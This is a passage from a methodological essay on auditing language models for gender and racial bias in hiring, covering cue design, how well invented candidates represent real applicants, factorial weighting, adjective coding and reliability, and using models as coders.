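| Senior, Mistral | 0.47* | 2.85 | 3.32 |

The wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, but the name line raised it in only four. In those four, the name line accounted for 32 to 59 per cent of the gap, though these shares are imprecise because the sample was small. For GPT-4o-mini, there is no sign that a man's name raised the salary. An audit of that model would find a gap in favour of men if it used the full set of cues, but probably not if it used only names, honorifics and pronouns.

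The rationales depended even more on the wording. In the main study, the share of warm adjectives was 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points higher for women, and the share of adjectives suggesting agency, such as "strong", was higher for men. But the researchers had put "caring" into women's profiles and "strong" into men's, and the models often repeated such words. When the follow-up kept the wording the same, the name line had a significant effect in only one of 16 comparisons, where the man's name reduced the share of agency adjectives.

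Keita and colleagues also counted the adjectives in the main study again, excluding the inserted words. They had to exclude the same words from both rationales in a pair. Excluding "strong" only from the men's rationales, because only the men's profiles contained it, would have created a gap even for a model that used the word equally often for everyone. In the regular role, the difference in warmth disappeared for Mistral after the recount and almost disappeared for GPT-4o-mini, while DeepSeek kept 70 per cent of its difference. A few models therefore added some stereotyping of their own, but most of the original pattern came from models repeating the inserted words.

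The small audit of GPT-5 used profiles with no personal descriptions, so the model could not have copied "empathetic" from a woman's profile.

### Groups that the models could not identify

As a perception check, Keita and colleagues asked four of the models to guess the candidate's race or ethnicity in 504 of the versions, with "cannot tell" as an allowed answer. They presented each candidate once with the full profile and once with only the honorific and name.

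| Intended group | Identified from full profile (%) | Identified from name only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| Asian | 99.1 | 81.2 |
| Black | 98.5 | 45.8 |
| Hispanic | 99.7 | 83.9 |
| Native American | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| White | 7.7 | 30.4 |

From the full profile, the models identified White candidates as White in only 8 per cent of answers and answered "cannot tell" in 87 per cent. The affiliation clause for White candidates mentioned a university alumni network and volunteer mentoring, which could apply to a candidate of any race. Comparing the Black and White versions therefore largely compares a candidate whose race is marked with one whose race is not. However, a "cannot tell" answer does not prove that the name had no influence, because a model may decline to guess a candidate's race and still respond to the name.

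Black candidates were recognizable mainly from their affiliations. Their names alone were enough in fewer than half of the answers, perhaps because more than a third of them had surnames, such as Johnson, that the team also used for White candidates. But the affiliations also signal qualifications. The clause for Black candidates mentions the National Society of Black Engineers and mentoring in science and technology, and the one for Hispanic candidates mentions fluent Spanish. If a model estimates a higher salary for a Hispanic candidate than for a White one, the reason may simply be the second language. Keita and colleagues therefore do not attribute the differences between groups to race alone.

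### Bundled or single cues

The case for bundled cues is that real applicants have them. A woman's application may combine her name with a women's network and a reference that calls her supportive, and a model that scores supportive people too low will harm women even if their names don't affect its scores. Removing every cue but the name could therefore make the model look fairer than it is. Crabtree and colleagues (2023) likewise accept that names that differ in both class and race can suit a study of discrimination, because the two may work together in real life.

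Results from a single cue are easier to interpret. If only the name line changes, the wording cannot explain the result, and an employer who wants to fix the problem knows where to start. A bundle of cues does not show which cue caused the gap, and it can also exaggerate the gap's size. Keita and colleagues gave every woman the wording for women and every man the wording for men, but in real applications men's and women's wording overlaps. Suppose 60 per cent of men's applications and 40 per cent of women's used the wording for men, and the rest used the wording for women. For Llama in the regular role, the wording's contribution would then fall to a fifth of 2.34 per cent, and the total gap would fall from 3.67 per cent to about 1.8 per cent.

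Researchers can get the benefits of both by varying the cues independently, as in the follow-up, and then working out the effect of any combination. Fully separating name, honorific, pronouns and wording would take 16 versions of each résumé, which is practical with a model. But some versions, such as "Mr. Nancy Wright (she/her)", would look like mistakes or carry a meaning of their own, so it makes sense to vary the name line as a unit. To turn the separate effects into a claim about women, researchers would also need to know how often women and men describe themselves in each way, which they can learn only from real applications.

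## How well invented candidates represent real applicants

An audit can mislead even with a well-chosen cue if its invented candidates don't resemble real job applicants. Researchers usually ask whether their profiles are "representative", which can mean both realism and coverage. A profile is realistic if it contains what a real application contains, such as employers, dates and a degree subject. A set of profiles has good coverage if it includes the kinds of people who apply, in roughly the right proportions. A thousand detailed résumés of software engineers would be realistic but cover only one occupation, while the same number of one-line descriptions drawn from a census would cover the workforce but not resemble applications.

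Even a sample of real people may not represent the population it comes from. Parziale and colleagues took their developers from GitHub but put two from each of five countries into every group of ten, so each group had as many Nigerians as Americans, although Americans form the site's largest community. They also kept only people with biographies in English and stated pronouns that appeared on a published list.

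### Construct or external validity

Ullasci and colleagues treat their doubts about the 24 profiles as a question of construct validity, whereas Parziale and colleagues treat theirs about GitHub users as a question of external validity. Both choices are defensible. Realism is nearly always a matter of construct validity, because a form with six entries has to represent a job-seeker. Coverage is also a matter of construct validity when the claim names a population, such as young Italian graduates, and the set of profiles has the wrong mix of them. It becomes a matter of external validity when someone extends the result beyond that population.

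The Italian team's worry that the profiles "may not capture the complexity of real job-seekers" could mean that each profile is too simple or that the profiles cover too narrow a range of people. An auditor has to know which, because adding detail to each profile won't widen that range, and adding more profiles of the same kind won't make them more realistic.

### What GPT-5 had to fill in

The 24 profiles are weakest on realism. None mentions an employer, a past job or a skill. They give only the length of a candidate's career and one of three broad labels that a single team member defined, so GPT-5 had to make up the rest of the career. The team used "Technical" to mean mostly manual work, but a reader who sees the word next to "Graduated" is more likely to think of an engineer.

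The labels seem to have largely determined the answers. Each field supplied 12 replies for women and 12 for men. Product, data and research jobs also account for 12 replies for each gender, as do sales and human resources combined, and the two categories for operations and quality control combined. The simplest explanation is that GPT-5 matched "Cognitive" to the first group of jobs, "Socio-Relational" to the second and "Technical" to the third. If so, gender could only affect the choice within a field, for example between sales and human resources. With a concrete history, such as six years as an electrician in Bari, the team could have tested whether GPT-5 draws different conclusions from the same career for a woman and a man.

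The profiles also cover real applicants unevenly. Six of the 24 are in the younger age band (up to 27) but have more than five years of experience, so these graduates must have started work before they turned 22. A third of the profiles have a background that the team defined as mostly manual work. Such backgrounds are presumably much rarer among real Italian graduates under 35.

### Equal weights for unequal groups

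These odd combinations come from the full factorial design, in which researchers create every possible combination of the values they have chosen. Ullasci and colleagues restricted the study to young graduates partly to keep such a design manageable. The design is useful because it makes the attributes unrelated to one another, so field and experience cannot explain a gap between women and men. It also lets researchers check whether the effect of gender changes with experience or field.

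The disadvantage is that every combination counts equally, however rare it is in practice. Suppose a model treats women and men alike in occupation group A but favours men by 10 percentage points in group B. The average gap is the mean of the two groups' gaps, weighted by each group's share of the profiles.

| Share of profiles in A | Share of profiles in B | Calculation | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
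| 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 | 9 |

The model behaves identically in all three rows. A factorial audit would report a gap of 5 points, but an employer would see a gap of about 1 point if most applicants came from A and about 9 if most came from B. If the model favoured women in A, the weights given to A and B could even determine which gender it appeared to favour overall.

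Social scientists have the same problem in conjoint analysis, where people choose between profiles, such as political candidates, with randomly combined attributes. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, point out that the average effect of one attribute depends on how the others are distributed, and that most experiments weight all profiles equally. They recommend averaging over the distribution of profiles in the real population.

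A hiring audit from the French freelance marketplace Malt shows how an average can hide such differences. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, combined attributes of real freelancers into 10,800 invented web developers and paired each with 16 project descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each pairing on a ten-point scale of hiring probability. On average, a woman's name raised the score by 0.002 points and an Arabic man's name by 0.001, but neither effect was statistically significant.

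But the score gap between the groups depended on the rest of the profile. When everything else matched the project perfectly, men with Arabic names scored 0.026 points lower than men with European names. When both had too little experience, the men with Arabic names scored about 0.045 points higher. Inexperienced developers made up a third of the profiles, and on a platform with fewer of them the average would shift towards a penalty for Arabic names. These differences are tiny next to the 2.25 points that a developer lost for insufficient experience. They show how opposite effects can average out to nearly zero, but they are not evidence of serious discrimination.

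Hoffmann and colleagues gave up representativeness to isolate the effect of each attribute. About 90 per cent of the platform's developers in this field have men's names, but women's names appear as often in the set as European or Arabic men's names. The team did follow the real population in leaving out Arabic women's names, which were extremely rare among these developers. This omission also removed the group in which gender and ethnicity might have had a combined effect.

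Researchers can get a realistic average from a factorial design by estimating the gap separately for each kind of candidate and weighting each gap by that kind's share of real applicants. One audit can therefore serve several employers, each with its own weights. Finding the weights is harder, since applicants for a job can differ from the people who already do it.

### Ways of building a set

Auditors can fill in a form, as the Italian team did, or start from richer material.

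| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Form or template | Exact control of every entry | Leaves out most of an application |
| Résumés written by a language model | Detailed text for any occupation | Candidates follow the model's idea of a typical résumé |
| Anonymized real résumés | Real careers and real writing | Covers only people whose résumés are available |
| Profiles matched to real vacancies | A realistic decision | Does not show who would apply |
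| Profiles drawn from population statistics | Realistic proportions | Depends on what surveys record |

Large collections of real résumés are hard to find, and Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that developers may already have used the available ones to train the models. They also wanted to know for certain which of two candidates was better qualified, which real résumés do not show, so they constructed their own. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) adds that real candidates differ in education, career and writing style, which makes the effect of a demographic cue hard to isolate. This is a serious problem in comparisons between different people, as in the GitHub study, but much less so when researchers put two names on the same résumé. For *Bias in the Tails*, the researchers built 1,073 résumés for 232 job titles from the standardized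 task descriptions in O\*NET, an American database of occupations, and paired them with real job postings.

Résumés written by a language model need to be checked. For *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), GPT-5.6 extracted the required qualifications from real job descriptions and wrote 14 basic résumés that met them, which the researchers expanded to 210 with variants. Fifteen experts from the relevant sectors judged whether the résumés suited the jobs, with average agreement of 81 per cent. This supports the claim that the candidates were qualified, but it doesn't establish that their résumés resembled those of real applicants, who rarely list exactly what an advertisement requires. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may prefer text in its own style, and they recommend scoring résumés with a model from a different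 family than the one that wrote them.

When a language model is given real résumés as examples, the résumés it writes are more realistic but share the examples' limits. For *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best*, Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) collected résumés through social media. Most came from people in technology and academia because of the researchers' professional contacts. A language model used these examples to generate 525 résumés in 21 professions. The researchers also tested 1,175 résumés from a public collection, which were less tidy and covered fields such as construction and fitness.

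They used both sets to test systems that rank résumés by their similarity to a job posting, and measured how often a résumé dropped out of the top group when the name on it was changed. When the new name signalled the other gender, this happened in 31.8 per cent of cases for the generated résumés and 25.5 per cent for the public ones. Both sets supported the conclusion that the rankings were unstable, but the estimate from the generated résumés was about a quarter higher. The invented text may not be the cause, since the sets also differed in occupations and job postings.

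Matching profiles to vacancies improves an audit's coverage of jobs rather than applicants. Gao and colleagues used 6,007 real postings, chosen to match the mix of large companies in the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. These postings cover those employers' vacancies well but provide no information about who applies for them.

A representative set of invented candidates also covers a range of quality. If every candidate is excellent, a model may accept them all, and a bias that affects only borderline cases will not appear. Yashwant and colleagues therefore include candidates who do not fit the job, which also lets them test whether a demographic cue helps an unqualified person.

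### PopResume: candidates drawn from a population

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) made the most systematic attempt at coverage, building 60,884 American résumés in five occupations. They drew employed people aged 18 to 44 from a 2023 Census Bureau survey and kept each person's actual combination of gender, race, age, state and education. They used a second survey, which follows households over many years, to estimate how much work experience such a person would have. They drew first names from official records by gender and age, and surnames from census figures by race. Fixed rules then turned each record into a résumé with fictional schools and standard job descriptions.

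Women and men in this set differ in education and experience as they do in the population. A gap in their scores is therefore not enough to show discrimination, and Yu and colleagues divide it into parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The total effect is the change in the average score if the candidates were men instead of women and everything that depends on gender changed accordingly. The effect through qualifications comes from education and experience, and the effect through proxies comes from names and addresses. The direct effect is the change that remains when education, experience, names and addresses stay as they would be for women. Suppose men score 3 points higher in total, with 2 points from longer experience, half a point from names and half a point from the direct effect. Under American law, an employer might be able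 to justify the 2 points as a business necessity, but not the rest. An audit with matched pairs cannot detect the 2 points because it gives both versions the same experience.

Yu and colleagues gave language models the text of the résumés and gave image-processing models pictures of them, some with a photograph. There were 120 cases, each combining an occupation, a format, a model and one of two characteristics (gender or race). In six cases, the direct and indirect effects were both significant but ran in opposite directions, so the total effect was close to zero. In 53 cases, qualifications and proxies both had significant effects. Of the 80 cases without a photograph, 49 showed a direct effect, although the résumés did not state gender or race.

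A model that is given only a résumé can respond only to what is in it, so the "direct" effect in that last result must come from something in the résumé that the measured variables fail to capture. It could be the names themselves, since the team merged variables with many values into broader categories for its estimates.

The set also omits the correlation between race and first name, which matters to audits of race. Yu and colleagues assume that first names depend only on gender and age, so a Black woman receives a first name drawn from those of all American women her age. Distinctively Black first names, the usual cue in correspondence audits, are therefore no more common among the Black candidates than among the White ones. The set also represents employed people, whereas real applicants include the unemployed. As the team acknowledges, the standardized text leaves out unusual careers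 and individual writing styles, which limits the set's realism despite its better coverage.

### Adding the employer

A realistic profile can still appear in an unrealistic situation. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took 111 real information technology résumés, changed the names and pronouns to signal whether the candidate was Black or White and female or male, and had the models decide whether to interview each candidate.

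Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fairness principles. In simple evaluations modelled on earlier studies, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions they also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10 per cent.

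With these additions, gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, although the instructions were the same. With the description of Meta, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points, and the gap for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model rose from 2 points to 11. All the gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, the reverse of the racial gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's page left the gaps about as large. The models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender. Shifting the internal signals associated with race and gender to a neutral value reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in the open models.

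The contrast may exist partly because the simple evaluations were too easy. Karvonen and Marks report how many candidates the four open models accepted.

| Model | Accepted in simple version (%) | Accepted in realistic version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95.2 | 79.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 92.8 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 85.6 | 53.5 |

When a model accepts 95.2 per cent of candidates across two equally large groups, the gap between the groups cannot exceed 9.6 points, because neither group's acceptance rate can exceed 100 per cent. A model that accepts fewer candidates has more borderline cases in which a name can change the decision. This limit can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma-3 27B accepted 83 per cent of candidates in the realistic version and still showed a bias.

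The experiment is strong evidence that a model that shows no bias in a simple audit may still show bias in a more detailed one. It is weaker evidence about the gaps in actual hiring, because the prompts contained a long text about company culture but no detailed job description, which real screening would normally include. Karvonen and Marks also cite a large study with job descriptions and locations that found gaps of only 1 to 2 per cent, so added detail does not always produce a large bias. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant usefully propose that a test should either match how people use these systems or be proven to predict real outcomes. Nobody has yet shown that the careers-page prompts or the six-line form predict such outcomes.

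### When one case is enough

Some auditors reply that they do not need a representative set of profiles because they only want to show that a bias can occur. One reproducible crash proves that a program has a bug, and by the same logic one reliable difference between matched profiles proves that a model can treat two people differently because of a cue. That claim does not depend on the proportions in the set. Hoffmann and colleagues make a related case for their factorial design, because they want to know how the model weighs attributes rather than how often each combination occurs.

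An audit that uses invented profiles can show that a model is biased, provided that somebody might plausibly submit those profiles. To conclude that a model is unbiased, an auditor needs good coverage of the candidates it will assess and the situations in which it will be used. The models in the simple evaluations by Karvonen and Marks looked fair, and bias appeared only in conditions that those evaluations had left out.

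The reply also does not apply to claims about how large or how common a bias is. American regulators compare groups' selection rates under the four-fifths rule, which treats a rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's as a warning sign. Those rates depend on who applies. Ullasci and colleagues also make a claim about frequency when they conclude that GPT-5 *tends* to associate women with emotional traits. Their adjective counts can support that claim for an equal mix of the three fields. To test it for Italian graduates as a whole, someone would have to count the adjectives separately by field and weight the results by the share of graduates working in each. The team's published spreadsheet makes the separate counts possible, but each would rest on only 36 adjectives per gender, from four profiles.

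## Construct validity of the result: coding free text into categories

In the audit of GPT-5, a researcher sorted the 216 adjectives into five categories before they could be used as evidence. Salary estimates and yes-or-no decisions do not need this step because they are already numbers or categories, but someone has to decide which other words "approachable" belongs with. That decision affects construct validity because the categories have to represent the concepts in the conclusion, such as emotional or strategic traits.

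### From a word to a p-value

An adjective such as "empathetic" reaches the statistical test in five steps.

1. GPT-5 writes the raw adjective in a reply.
2. A researcher lists every different word once and gives it a code, a short note of its meaning such as "understands how others feel".
3. The researcher groups similar codes into a category. "Empathetic", "approachable" and "supportive" all go under "Relational & Emotional".
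4. Each use of a word adds one to its category's count for women or for men. The relational counts come to 27 and 11.
5. The chi-square test compares the counts for all the categories.

The p-value from the last step accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that another researcher would have grouped the words differently in the third step.

The researcher has to choose how many categories to use. Leaving more than 30 different adjectives uncategorized would make most counts too small to test. Grouping them into only two or three categories can combine words used more often for women with words used more often for men, so the differences cancel out.

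Drawing the borders between categories also takes judgement. Ullasci and colleagues put "determined" under practical and reliable traits and "ambitious" under leadership, although the words are close in meaning. They also count "experienced" as a practical trait, but GPT-5 may have been repeating the "Senior" entry in the profile, much as the models tested by Keita and colleagues repeated adjectives from the résumés.

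A coder's expectations can also affect the categories if the coder knows which gender a word belongs to. The Italian team sorted each distinct word only once, so "reliable" could not have gone into one category for women and another for men. But a coder who knows that "supportive" came mostly from women's replies may be more inclined to group it with "empathetic" than with "responsible". The article does not mention hiding gender from the coder. The description of the team's spreadsheet, *2WFSS25-Gender-Bias-in-Generative-AI-assisted-Recruitment-Processes*, lists the separate counts for women and men before the grouping into categories, so the coder may well have seen them.

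### Consensus and reliability

One author did the open coding, and the other three checked it until all four agreed. This helped to catch mistakes and eccentric readings, and it means four people were willing to defend the result. The team also says it limited subjectivity by following procedures from grounded theory, a method of developing concepts from qualitative material.

Consensus does not measure reliability, which is the degree to which coders working separately would produce the same result. The three reviewers saw the first coder's categories before forming their own view, and people who check a finished grouping tend to accept it if it looks reasonable. Even if they had objected to a third of the words, the process would still have ended in full agreement. Grounded theory procedures don't measure reliability either, since their main purpose is to find useful concepts rather than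 to produce counts that a second team could reproduce.

To measure reliability, two people code the same items independently and compare their answers. For example, each might decide whether each of 100 adjectives is relational.

| | Coder B: relational | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: relational | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: other | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 words, but some of that agreement would occur even if both were guessing. Two coders who each labelled 30 per cent of the words as relational at random would both say "relational" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the words and both say "other" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

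kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Methodologists dispute what value is good enough. In the table, 80 per cent agreement is weaker than it sounds, because coder B agrees on only 20 of the 30 words that coder A calls relational.

Experts with written instructions can agree about as poorly. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 specialists answer a fixed set of questions about 445 papers that introduced benchmarks (standard tests for language models). Two people reviewed 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a variant of kappa that calculates chance agreement differently. Sorting single adjectives is probably easier than judging a whole paper, but the audit of GPT-5 had no second independent coder, so its level of agreement is unknown.

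High reliability does not show that the coding is correct, because coders can share a mistake. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five language models sort teachers' messages to an AI tool into 72 categories. An independent expert then compared pairs of codings without knowing who or what had produced them. The human coders agreed moderately well, by the study's standards, on a category for English language arts skills. But where a human coder and another coder disagreed about that category, the expert accepted 30 per cent of the human coders' uses of it, against 61 per cent of the models' uses. The human coders seem to have shared too narrow a reading of the category, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a different expert might have sided with them.

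### How far the result depends on the categories

The published counts can be used to check how much the grouping matters. The table below keeps the three categories with the largest gaps between women and men and merges the other two, which cover strategic and organizational words. Each gender has 108 adjectives, so the merged row must contain the remaining 47 and 35.

| Category | Women | Men | Expected for each | Contribution to chi-squared |
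|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | 27 | 11 | 19 | 6.7 |
| Leadership | 13 | 25 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Practical | 21 | 37 | 29 | 4.4 |
| All others | 47 | 35 | 41 | 1.8 |
| Total | 108 | 108 | | 16.7 |

A chi-squared of 16.7 with four categories gives a p-value of about 0.0008. A different coder could have counted ten of the women's 27 relational words as practical, perhaps because "supportive" can describe a dependable colleague as well as a kind one. The relational row would then become 17 and 11, and the practical row 31 and 37. Chi-squared would fall to 7.4 and the p-value would rise to about 0.06, so the result would no longer be significant.

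This is only an illustration. Ullasci and colleagues used their own five categories, and nothing suggests that they misplaced ten words. But other groupings of the same counts also give different results.

| Coding | Chi-squared | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The team's five categories | 17.2 | 0.002 |
| Strategic and organizational words merged | 16.7 | 0.0008 |
| Leadership and practical words merged | 17.2 | 0.0007 |
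| Relational and practical words merged | 6.1 | 0.11 |
| Strategic and organizational merged, ten of the women's relational words counted as practical | 7.4 | 0.06 |

Men have more leadership words and more practical words, so merging these two categories changes little, and it hardly matters whether "determined" belongs with "ambitious". The boundary between relational and practical words matters more, because merging those categories gives women and men 48 adjectives each, and the difference that the article emphasizes disappears.

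The result can survive a few mistakes. Moving nine of the women's words instead of ten leaves the p-value just below 0.05, and nine is a third of all their relational words. On the other hand, the team made only 30-odd decisions about 216 uses, so one or two frequent words could account for ten uses. Recoding a word would normally move the men's uses of it as well, which softens the effect. If two of the men's relational words moved along with the ten, the p-value would be 0.03. (All of these figures treat the adjectives as independent, although every reply supplied three.)

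### Making the coding more trustworthy

Blind coding would have taken the Italian team very little effort. Someone could have given the coder an alphabetical list of the distinct adjectives, with no counts and no genders. A second person could have sorted the same list independently, and the team could have calculated kappa before discussing the disagreements. Weighting the agreement by how often each word occurs would also help, because a dispute over a word used 12 times affects the result more than one over a word used once. Other researchers can still code the published replies this way.

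Blind coders also need to know what the categories mean. A codebook gives each category a definition, examples and rules for difficult cases. It might define relational words as those about responding to other people's feelings or needs, which would include "supportive" but exclude "persuasive", which is about influencing people. Bean and colleagues based their initial codebook on earlier research and wrote it before the reviewers began.

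Researchers who take their categories from the replies risk fitting them to accidental patterns. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) proposes dividing the texts at random. Researchers explore one part freely and settle the codebook, then estimate the effect on the other part, which they use only once. With 216 adjectives, halving the data would make a real difference harder to detect. An auditor can avoid that loss by submitting the prompts again, then using the old replies to build the codebook and the new ones for the test.

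A validated word list removes the coder's discretion, because anyone who applies it gets the same counts. Psychologists have such lists for warmth and for agency (assertiveness and competence). Counting listed words can still misclassify a word in context, and it misses words that aren't on the list. Open coding is better at finding unexpected patterns. In the audit of GPT-5, the gap for practical words was 16, as large as the gap for relational words, and a study that counted only warm words would have missed the practical gap.

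None of these methods yields a uniquely correct set of categories, so auditors should also report the result under several reasonable codings, as in the table above. Ideally, they should choose these codings in advance, because someone who tries enough groupings will eventually find one that gives a significant result.

### Language models as coders

A person can sort thirty adjectives into categories in a few minutes. An audit with hundreds of thousands of written rationales, like that of Keita and colleagues, needs a computer to sort them, and researchers increasingly use a language model for this work.

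Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how coding text with a language model affects a study's conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science datasets, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each, they ran the same regression with the human labels and with a model's labels. They counted the model-based result as wrong if it showed a significant difference where the human-based result did not, showed none where the human-based result did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

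The error rate, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, was about 31 per cent for the best models and 50 per cent for the smallest. Random labels gave 53 per cent. With GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, researchers would have reported a difference in 26 per cent of the cases where none existed and missed 32 per cent of the real differences.

These figures partly reflect a strict standard. When the human labels give a p-value of 0.04, changing a few labels can push it above 0.05 without altering the overall pattern much, and errors were most common near that threshold. The models are also old by now, but greater accuracy does not remove the problem. On one task, some labels scored 96 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy and still led to wrong conclusions 16 per cent of the time.

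In the audit of GPT-5, ten mistakes among 216 adjectives would mean an accuracy of 95 per cent, which most researchers would consider excellent. Yet if all ten were women's relational words labelled as practical, they would make the four-category result non-significant. Ten mistakes spread evenly over both genders and all categories would hardly affect it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) likewise separates random from systematic errors and warns that either kind can lead to wrong inferences even when coders agree closely.

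Coding errors threaten an audit most when they depend on the group being studied. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found that when models coded interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, their errors were related to the characteristics of the people interviewed. Human coders make such errors too. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) analyses a dataset in which people described an emotional event, researchers removed the word for the emotion, and five readers tried to identify it. The readers were wrong 27.8 per cent of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6 per cent for women's.

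A model that codes another model's replies could also share the stereotype under investigation. If "Gender: Female" appears next to "supportive", the coding model may be more likely to label the word as emotional, and auditors would then attribute its bias to the model they are testing. Auditors can reduce this risk by removing names, pronouns and gender labels before coding. The wording of the coding prompt also matters. When a GPT-based judge chose the better of two software tests in *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), distracting text in the prompt lowered its accuracy from 77 to 63 per cent, although the tests were the same.

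Researchers who can choose the model and prompt can easily manipulate the result. Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a significant result for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where there was no real difference. With at least 90 combinations for every task, an occasional false positive is unsurprising, but the figure was still 70 per cent when they kept only the seven best models. They recommend that researchers register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

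Researchers usually check a model's coding against a sample coded by people. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) rightly recommends measuring the errors in each category and their effect on the final estimate, instead of relying on average accuracy. An audit should also check the coding separately for each gender. It is also useful to recalculate the results after correcting known errors. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of the English verb "consider", did this for a set of 1,428 cases with all 12 known errors corrected, and the order and approximate size of the proportions stayed the same.

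Human coding is also an imperfect standard. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the models agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another, which would normally count against the models. But when an expert compared a human's coding with a model's and preferred one of them, the human's was chosen 51.5 per cent of the time, which is no clear preference. The choice of model mattered more, with the expert preferring Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59 per cent of such comparisons and Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 37 per cent.

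### Whether the outcome measures bias

If the adjectives were coded perfectly, they would show that GPT-5 describes women and men differently, but whether that is bias depends on the definition. Ullasci and colleagues define bias as a systematic distortion in a model's results that reproduces unfair representations or unfair treatment. The adjectives, which concern representation, differed significantly between women and men, but the suggested jobs and industries, which are closer to treatment, did not.

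There is a good argument that such a difference would be unfair as a representation. Nothing in the profiles indicates that the women are more empathetic than the men, so a model that regularly describes them that way must be inferring it from gender. It is much less clear that the description puts women at a disadvantage. "Empathetic" may help someone applying for a job in human resources but not someone applying to run a production line. To show harm, an auditor would have to test whether recruiters, or other models, rate candidates lower when given these descriptions.

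Vague concepts are common in research on language models. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78 per cent defined their target concept, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured the target concept. Bean and colleagues recommend stating a precise definition, saying what it leaves out, and measuring the concept's components separately. For the audit of GPT-5, that would mean separate conclusions about stereotyped description and unequal job suggestions, instead of one about "gender bias".

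Numerical outcomes need the same scrutiny as coded text. Equal selection rates do not show that a model can recognize a good candidate, because a coin toss would also select every group equally often. Yet many hiring audits compare how often a model selects women and men, or Black and White candidates, and treat equal rates as a sign of fairness.

Castleman and colleagues tested both properties by building résumés with a known order of merit. They collected 186 job descriptions and divided the qualifications in each into required and preferred. A basic résumé met the requirements exactly. They made a weaker version by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and a stronger one by adding the same number of preferred qualifications, so the better candidate in each pair had every relevant qualification the other had, and more. The models could choose either candidate or decline to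 choose.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model chose the better candidate. Where there are two figures, the lower is for résumés written by Claude and the higher is for résumés written by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart (%) | Three qualifications apart (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93 | 99 |
| GPT-5 | 83–90 | 98–99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88 | 98 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73 | 91–95 |
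| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67 | 73–81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59 | 86–97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50 | 76–88 |

Many of the models could not consistently pick the better candidate, especially when the two were close. Most of these models failed by declining to choose. Llama 3.3 70B's low score, for instance, comes almost entirely from pairs in which it made no choice. But the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B picked the weaker candidate in 65 per cent of its errors.

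Castleman and colleagues also paired equally qualified candidates who differed in signs of race and gender. When forced to choose, GPT-5 selected candidates from the four groups at almost equal rates. An audit limited to selection rates would have passed the model, although it failed to choose the better candidate in 10 to 17 per cent of the closest unequal pairs. Conversely, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest scores in the table, but its selection rates differed between groups. Fairness between groups and skill at judging candidates are therefore separate properties, and an audit has to measure both.

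The order of merit is known only for pairs in which one candidate is better in every relevant respect, whereas recruiters often have to weigh a degree against three more years of experience. The scores are also somewhat inflated, since they fell by an average of 9 percentage points when the team used real résumés from an online forum.

Audits of descriptions could borrow the idea. The Italian study's profiles contain nothing that makes any adjective correct or incorrect, but an auditor could add a relevant fact to half of them, for example that the candidate settles disputes between colleagues. If the fact made "empathetic" more common for everyone, the category would be measuring something real. If GPT-5 called women empathetic even without the fact but men only with it, the audit would have found a double standard, which is much closer to bias than a difference in word counts is.

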